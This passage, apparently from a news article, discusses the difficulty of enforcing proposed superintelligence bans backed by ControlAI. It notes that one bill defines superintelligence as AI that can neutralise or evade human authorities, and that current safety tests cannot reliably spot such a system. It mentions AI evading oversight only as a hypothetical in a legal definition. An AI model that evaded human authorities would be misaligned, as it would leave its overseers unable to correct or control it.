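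Political will would not solve all of ControlAI's problems, either. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade human authorities. To enforce the bill, a regulator would have to recognise such a system before it did any damage, and current safety tests can't reliably identify one. The American bill adds a limit on computation, which is easier to check but could miss a dangerous system that needed less. Even a prime minister who wanted the ban would have to ask researchers how to tell which systems it covered.
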